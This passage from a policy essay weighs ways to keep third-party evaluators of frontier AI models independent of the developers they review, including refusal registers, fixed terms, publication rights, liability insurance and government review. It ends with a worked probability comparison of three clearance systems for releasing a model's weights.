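A rule could require both developers and evaluators to report the start of any serious discussion, its scope and why it ended. Having reports from both would help with the FDA's objection that the agency could hardly punish someone for hiding a review it didn't know about. Enforcement should also be easier than it would have been for ethics boards, because there are far fewer evaluators. But developers could still sound out evaluators informally or guess from past reviews which one would be the most lenient.

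Developers can also look for evaluators who will accept convenient terms, such as less access or a longer ban on publishing. Brundage and colleagues favor standard contracts partly to prevent this.

A register would cost little, but it would do little to stop reviewers from catering to developers or to improve reviewers' access. If a refusal looked bad on the record, a developer might also avoid early outside tests that could help it fix problems. The evidence for a register is mostly theoretical. It comes from economic models in which buyers can act on what they learn, but the people an AI model might harm usually can't.

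### Fixed terms

An evaluator with a fixed term has less reason to fear dismissal. In the earlier example, an auditor that earned $1 million a year and hoped for nine more years of work stood to lose about $6.2 million by offending the developer. If it instead had a guaranteed five-year term that the developer could renew once, it would initially risk losing only the second term, with a present value of about $2.9 million. By the last year of the first term, this would rise to about $4 million, so the auditor might become more lenient as renewal approached. A single term with no renewal would remove the threat, unless the auditor hoped for other work from the developer.

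A fixed term also gives the evaluator time to learn how a company works, and it could guarantee access to new models throughout. But if developers chose the evaluator, they could keep a lenient one for years. Even an assigned evaluator might grow too familiar with the people it reviewed. Koivula and Tlaie's rotation rule is meant to limit this.

The evidence on fixed terms is weak. Neither Gujarat's old three-year limit nor the European rotation rule for rating agencies combined a guaranteed term with appointment by an outside body.

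### A guaranteed right to publish

In June 2026, Anthropic proposed that the law require evaluators to publish a review of each developer's latest risk report. The proposal, as quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, would require evaluators to protect confidential information but otherwise place few limits on what they published. They could criticize the developer's conduct during the review. A law could set a deadline for requesting redactions, let a public body settle disputes, and void any contract that gave the developer a veto over publication.

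Giving evaluators the right to publish their findings would stop developers from suppressing a finished review. It would also make leniency riskier, because other experts could examine the evaluator's reasoning. Wang and Xu's model supports such a right, but the SEC's disappointing experience with unpaid, unsolicited ratings suggests that it needs funding.

A developer could also punish a critical evaluator by restricting its access next time. Brundage and colleagues propose that when a company withholds information without a good reason, auditors should treat the omission as evidence against it, which they call an "adverse inference". This would give companies a reason to disclose, but only if evaluators could report such an inference without losing future access.

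Some secrecy is necessary. A detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen could be dangerous, and publishing test questions can spoil them for later use. Brundage and colleagues would let evaluators send the full report to the company's board and sometimes to regulators, and publish a summary or redacted version.

### Mandatory liability insurance

Weil proposes requiring developers to carry insurance against the harm they cause. The government would set the minimum coverage and check that insurers could pay. Insurers would assess the developers, or hire independent evaluators to do it, and could demand safety improvements as a condition of coverage. An insurer that was too lenient would have to pay more in claims.

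Developers could still shop for the cheapest policy, but an insurer that underestimated the risk would bear the loss. A rating agency that won business with the most generous rating collected its fee and left investors with the loss. Suppose a developer's expected claims are $10 million a year, and five insurers make independent estimates that are right on average but typically miss by $3 million. The lowest estimate will average about $6.5 million. An insurer that charged only that much would lose money, so insurers would have to learn to add a margin.

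Insurance could also reduce the evaluator's dependence on the developer for access. A developer that couldn't operate without coverage would have to answer the insurer's questions, and Weil expects insurers to charge more when a model is hard to assess. According to a post from the Institute for Law and AI, an insurer covering several companies would gain from shared safety work that no single company has enough reason to fund.

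These incentives are weakest for the worst disasters. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 billion of harm, and the policy pays at most $50 million. The expected harm is $10 million, but the insurer expects to pay only $50,000. Weil acknowledges this limit and would require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and bear liability for false ones. He would also keep public oversight of the risks that premiums don't reflect. He also suggests making all frontier developers share the cost of a catastrophe caused by one of them, as American nuclear operators do.

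Under Weil's plan, a move to open weights would make the insurer reassess the developer's risk and price. That is the right time for a review, but an insurer pays only if someone can prove the developer is liable. If victims can't trace the harm to a model, or a court blames the person who retrained it, the insurer loses nothing by having been lenient. Commercial policies also usually run for a year, so an insurer worried about a released model could decline to renew while the weights remained public. Ball's protection from lawsuits over customer misuse would weaken the insurer's incentive further by removing some claims it would otherwise have to pay.

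The insurance market isn't ready for such a mandate. State regulators have approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies, according to reporting that CSIS cites. Specialist AI policies cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer, and OpenAI reportedly has only about $300 million of coverage. Insurers also fear that one fault in a popular model could produce thousands of claims at once. CSIS describes an industry report suggesting about $500 million of private coverage, then a shared industry fund in the low tens of billions for losses above that, and government support for losses beyond the fund.

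Weil points out that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before they had much loss data, and that fire insurers helped create the testing company Underwriters Laboratories. These cases show that insurers can support serious inspections, but he doesn't compare similar companies with and without such insurance. Cyber insurance, the closest modern market, is less encouraging. CSIS reports that it took about 20 years to mature and never developed the inspections that would have let insurers reduce risk as well as price it.

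A mandate would also have to stop developers from buying policies from insurers they own, since those insurers would depend entirely on them. For extreme risks, AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds, whose investors would lose money in a disaster. Developers with worse scores on a safety index would pay investors more. The article likens the index to a credit rating, so whoever produced it would need protection from the pressures that affected the rating agencies.

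People promoting these ideas may benefit from them. Miles Brundage runs AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI audits, and Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) lists Fathom and an AI insurance company among AVERI's funders. The proposals may still be right, but these interests are a reason to want evidence from people with no stake in selling audits or insurance.

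### Review by the government itself

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, wants the federal government to test models and inspect developers' safety practices itself. Under its proposal, accredited private verifiers could help later, but only the government would impose binding consequences. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for aircraft-style rules that would let the government block or reverse a dangerous release. For open weights, only the power to block would be of much use.

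A developer that needs one national government's approval can't use another's instead, and a publicly funded agency doesn't depend on developers for income. The agency would still need a legal right to access, because developers could otherwise decline its reviews, as Anthropic did with Britain's AI Security Institute.

Government reviewers might instead be too few, too slow or too close to the industry. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposal to require testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI testing body. Under the proposal, CAISI couldn't block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, so an understaffed agency would let models through by default. Without a deadline, it could delay useful models for months. A compromise would let closed models proceed when the time ran out but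 hold back open-weight models.

*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues) cites a comparison of nine auditing systems in which public bodies, or private auditors they appointed, tended to be more involved where risks were high and information was sensitive. The comparison also found that too much public involvement might make the system less efficient. It shows how governments usually divide the work, but it doesn't show that government reviewers make fewer mistakes. New York City's weak enforcement of its hiring law shows that a public reviewer can miss a great deal even when the companies it reviews don't pay it.

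An agency can also be captured without taking fees from developers. Its officials may hope for jobs at AI companies, depend on developers for technical advice, or face pressure from politicians who want a national champion to succeed. If the agency is the only reviewer, this may go unnoticed. Publishing its reports and letting an outside group repeat some of its tests would make capture easier to detect.

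### One release under three systems

Suppose a developer wants to publish a model's weights and first needs clearance from any one of five qualified evaluators. With some retraining, the model could seriously help someone make a pathogen, but nobody knows this yet. Each evaluator has a 20 percent chance of missing the danger and a 10 percent chance of wrongly refusing a safe model, and their errors are independent.

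**Free choice with hidden refusals.** The developer asks one evaluator, which refuses to clear the model and can't say so publicly. A second also refuses. The third misses the danger, and the developer publishes the weights with the third evaluator's report. The chance that at least one of the five evaluators would clear the model is 67 percent. If half of all models submitted were dangerous, about 40 percent of those cleared would be dangerous too. The public can't tell whether a model was cleared at its first review or after four refusals. Evaluators also learn that being strict loses them clients.

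**Free choice with registered refusals.** The developer can still try all five evaluators, so its chance of eventually getting a clearance is unchanged, but its chance of getting one with no refusal on record falls to 20 percent. The first evaluator refuses and the second clears 16 percent of dangerous models (0.8 × 0.2) and 9 percent of safe ones (0.1 × 0.9). If half of all models are dangerous, a model with that record has a 64 percent chance of being dangerous, up from 50 percent before any review.

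The register helps only if someone acts on this information before publication. For instance, the law could require a further review after any refusal. The register also can't expose a developer that picks a lenient evaluator from the start. If one of the five evaluators clears 60 percent of dangerous models, the developer can go to that evaluator first and will usually have no refusal to report.

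**Assignment by lot with pooled fees and back-checks.** A public body picks one evaluator by lot, and a compulsory fund pays it. The evaluator needs to be able to retrain the model because, as Thurnherr and colleagues point out, anyone who downloads the weights can do so too. If the evaluator clears the model, a government institute with the same error rates repeats the main tests before the developer can publish. A dangerous model is released only if both miss the danger, which has a 4 percent chance of happening.

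| | Free choice, hidden refusals | Free choice, registered refusals | Lot, pooled fees and back-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous model gets cleared | 67% | 67% | 4% |
| Dangerous model gets cleared with no refusal on record | Nobody keeps a record | 20% | 4% |
| Dangerous model gets cleared if one evaluator is lenient | 84% | 84%, or 60% with no refusal on record | 5.6% |
| Safe model gets cleared | Almost 100% | Almost 100%, or 90% with no refusal on record | 81% |

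Much of the improvement comes from the back-check. Assignment alone would still let 20 percent of dangerous models through, or 28 percent if one of the five evaluators were lenient. With the back-check, however, 19 percent of safe models would fail at least one review. Their developers would need a way to appeal, which would add further delay.

The 4 percent figure also depends on the reviewers' errors being independent. If their errors had a correlation of 0.25, the figure would double to 8 percent, and if they all relied on the same faulty test, the back-check would add nothing. A developer could also make a trivial change after each refusal and ask for a new draw. Five attempts would raise its chance of publishing the dangerous model from 4 to about 18 percent, so the same evaluator and institute should handle any resubmission.

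Even this system would depend on the developer to hand over the right model and provide enough time and computing power to test it. The institute would need protection from political pressure, and someone would have to decide in advance how dangerous a model must be before the reviewers refuse it. If a dangerous model got through, the public might never connect the harm to the release, so nobody would know which of the reviewers' methods to fix.
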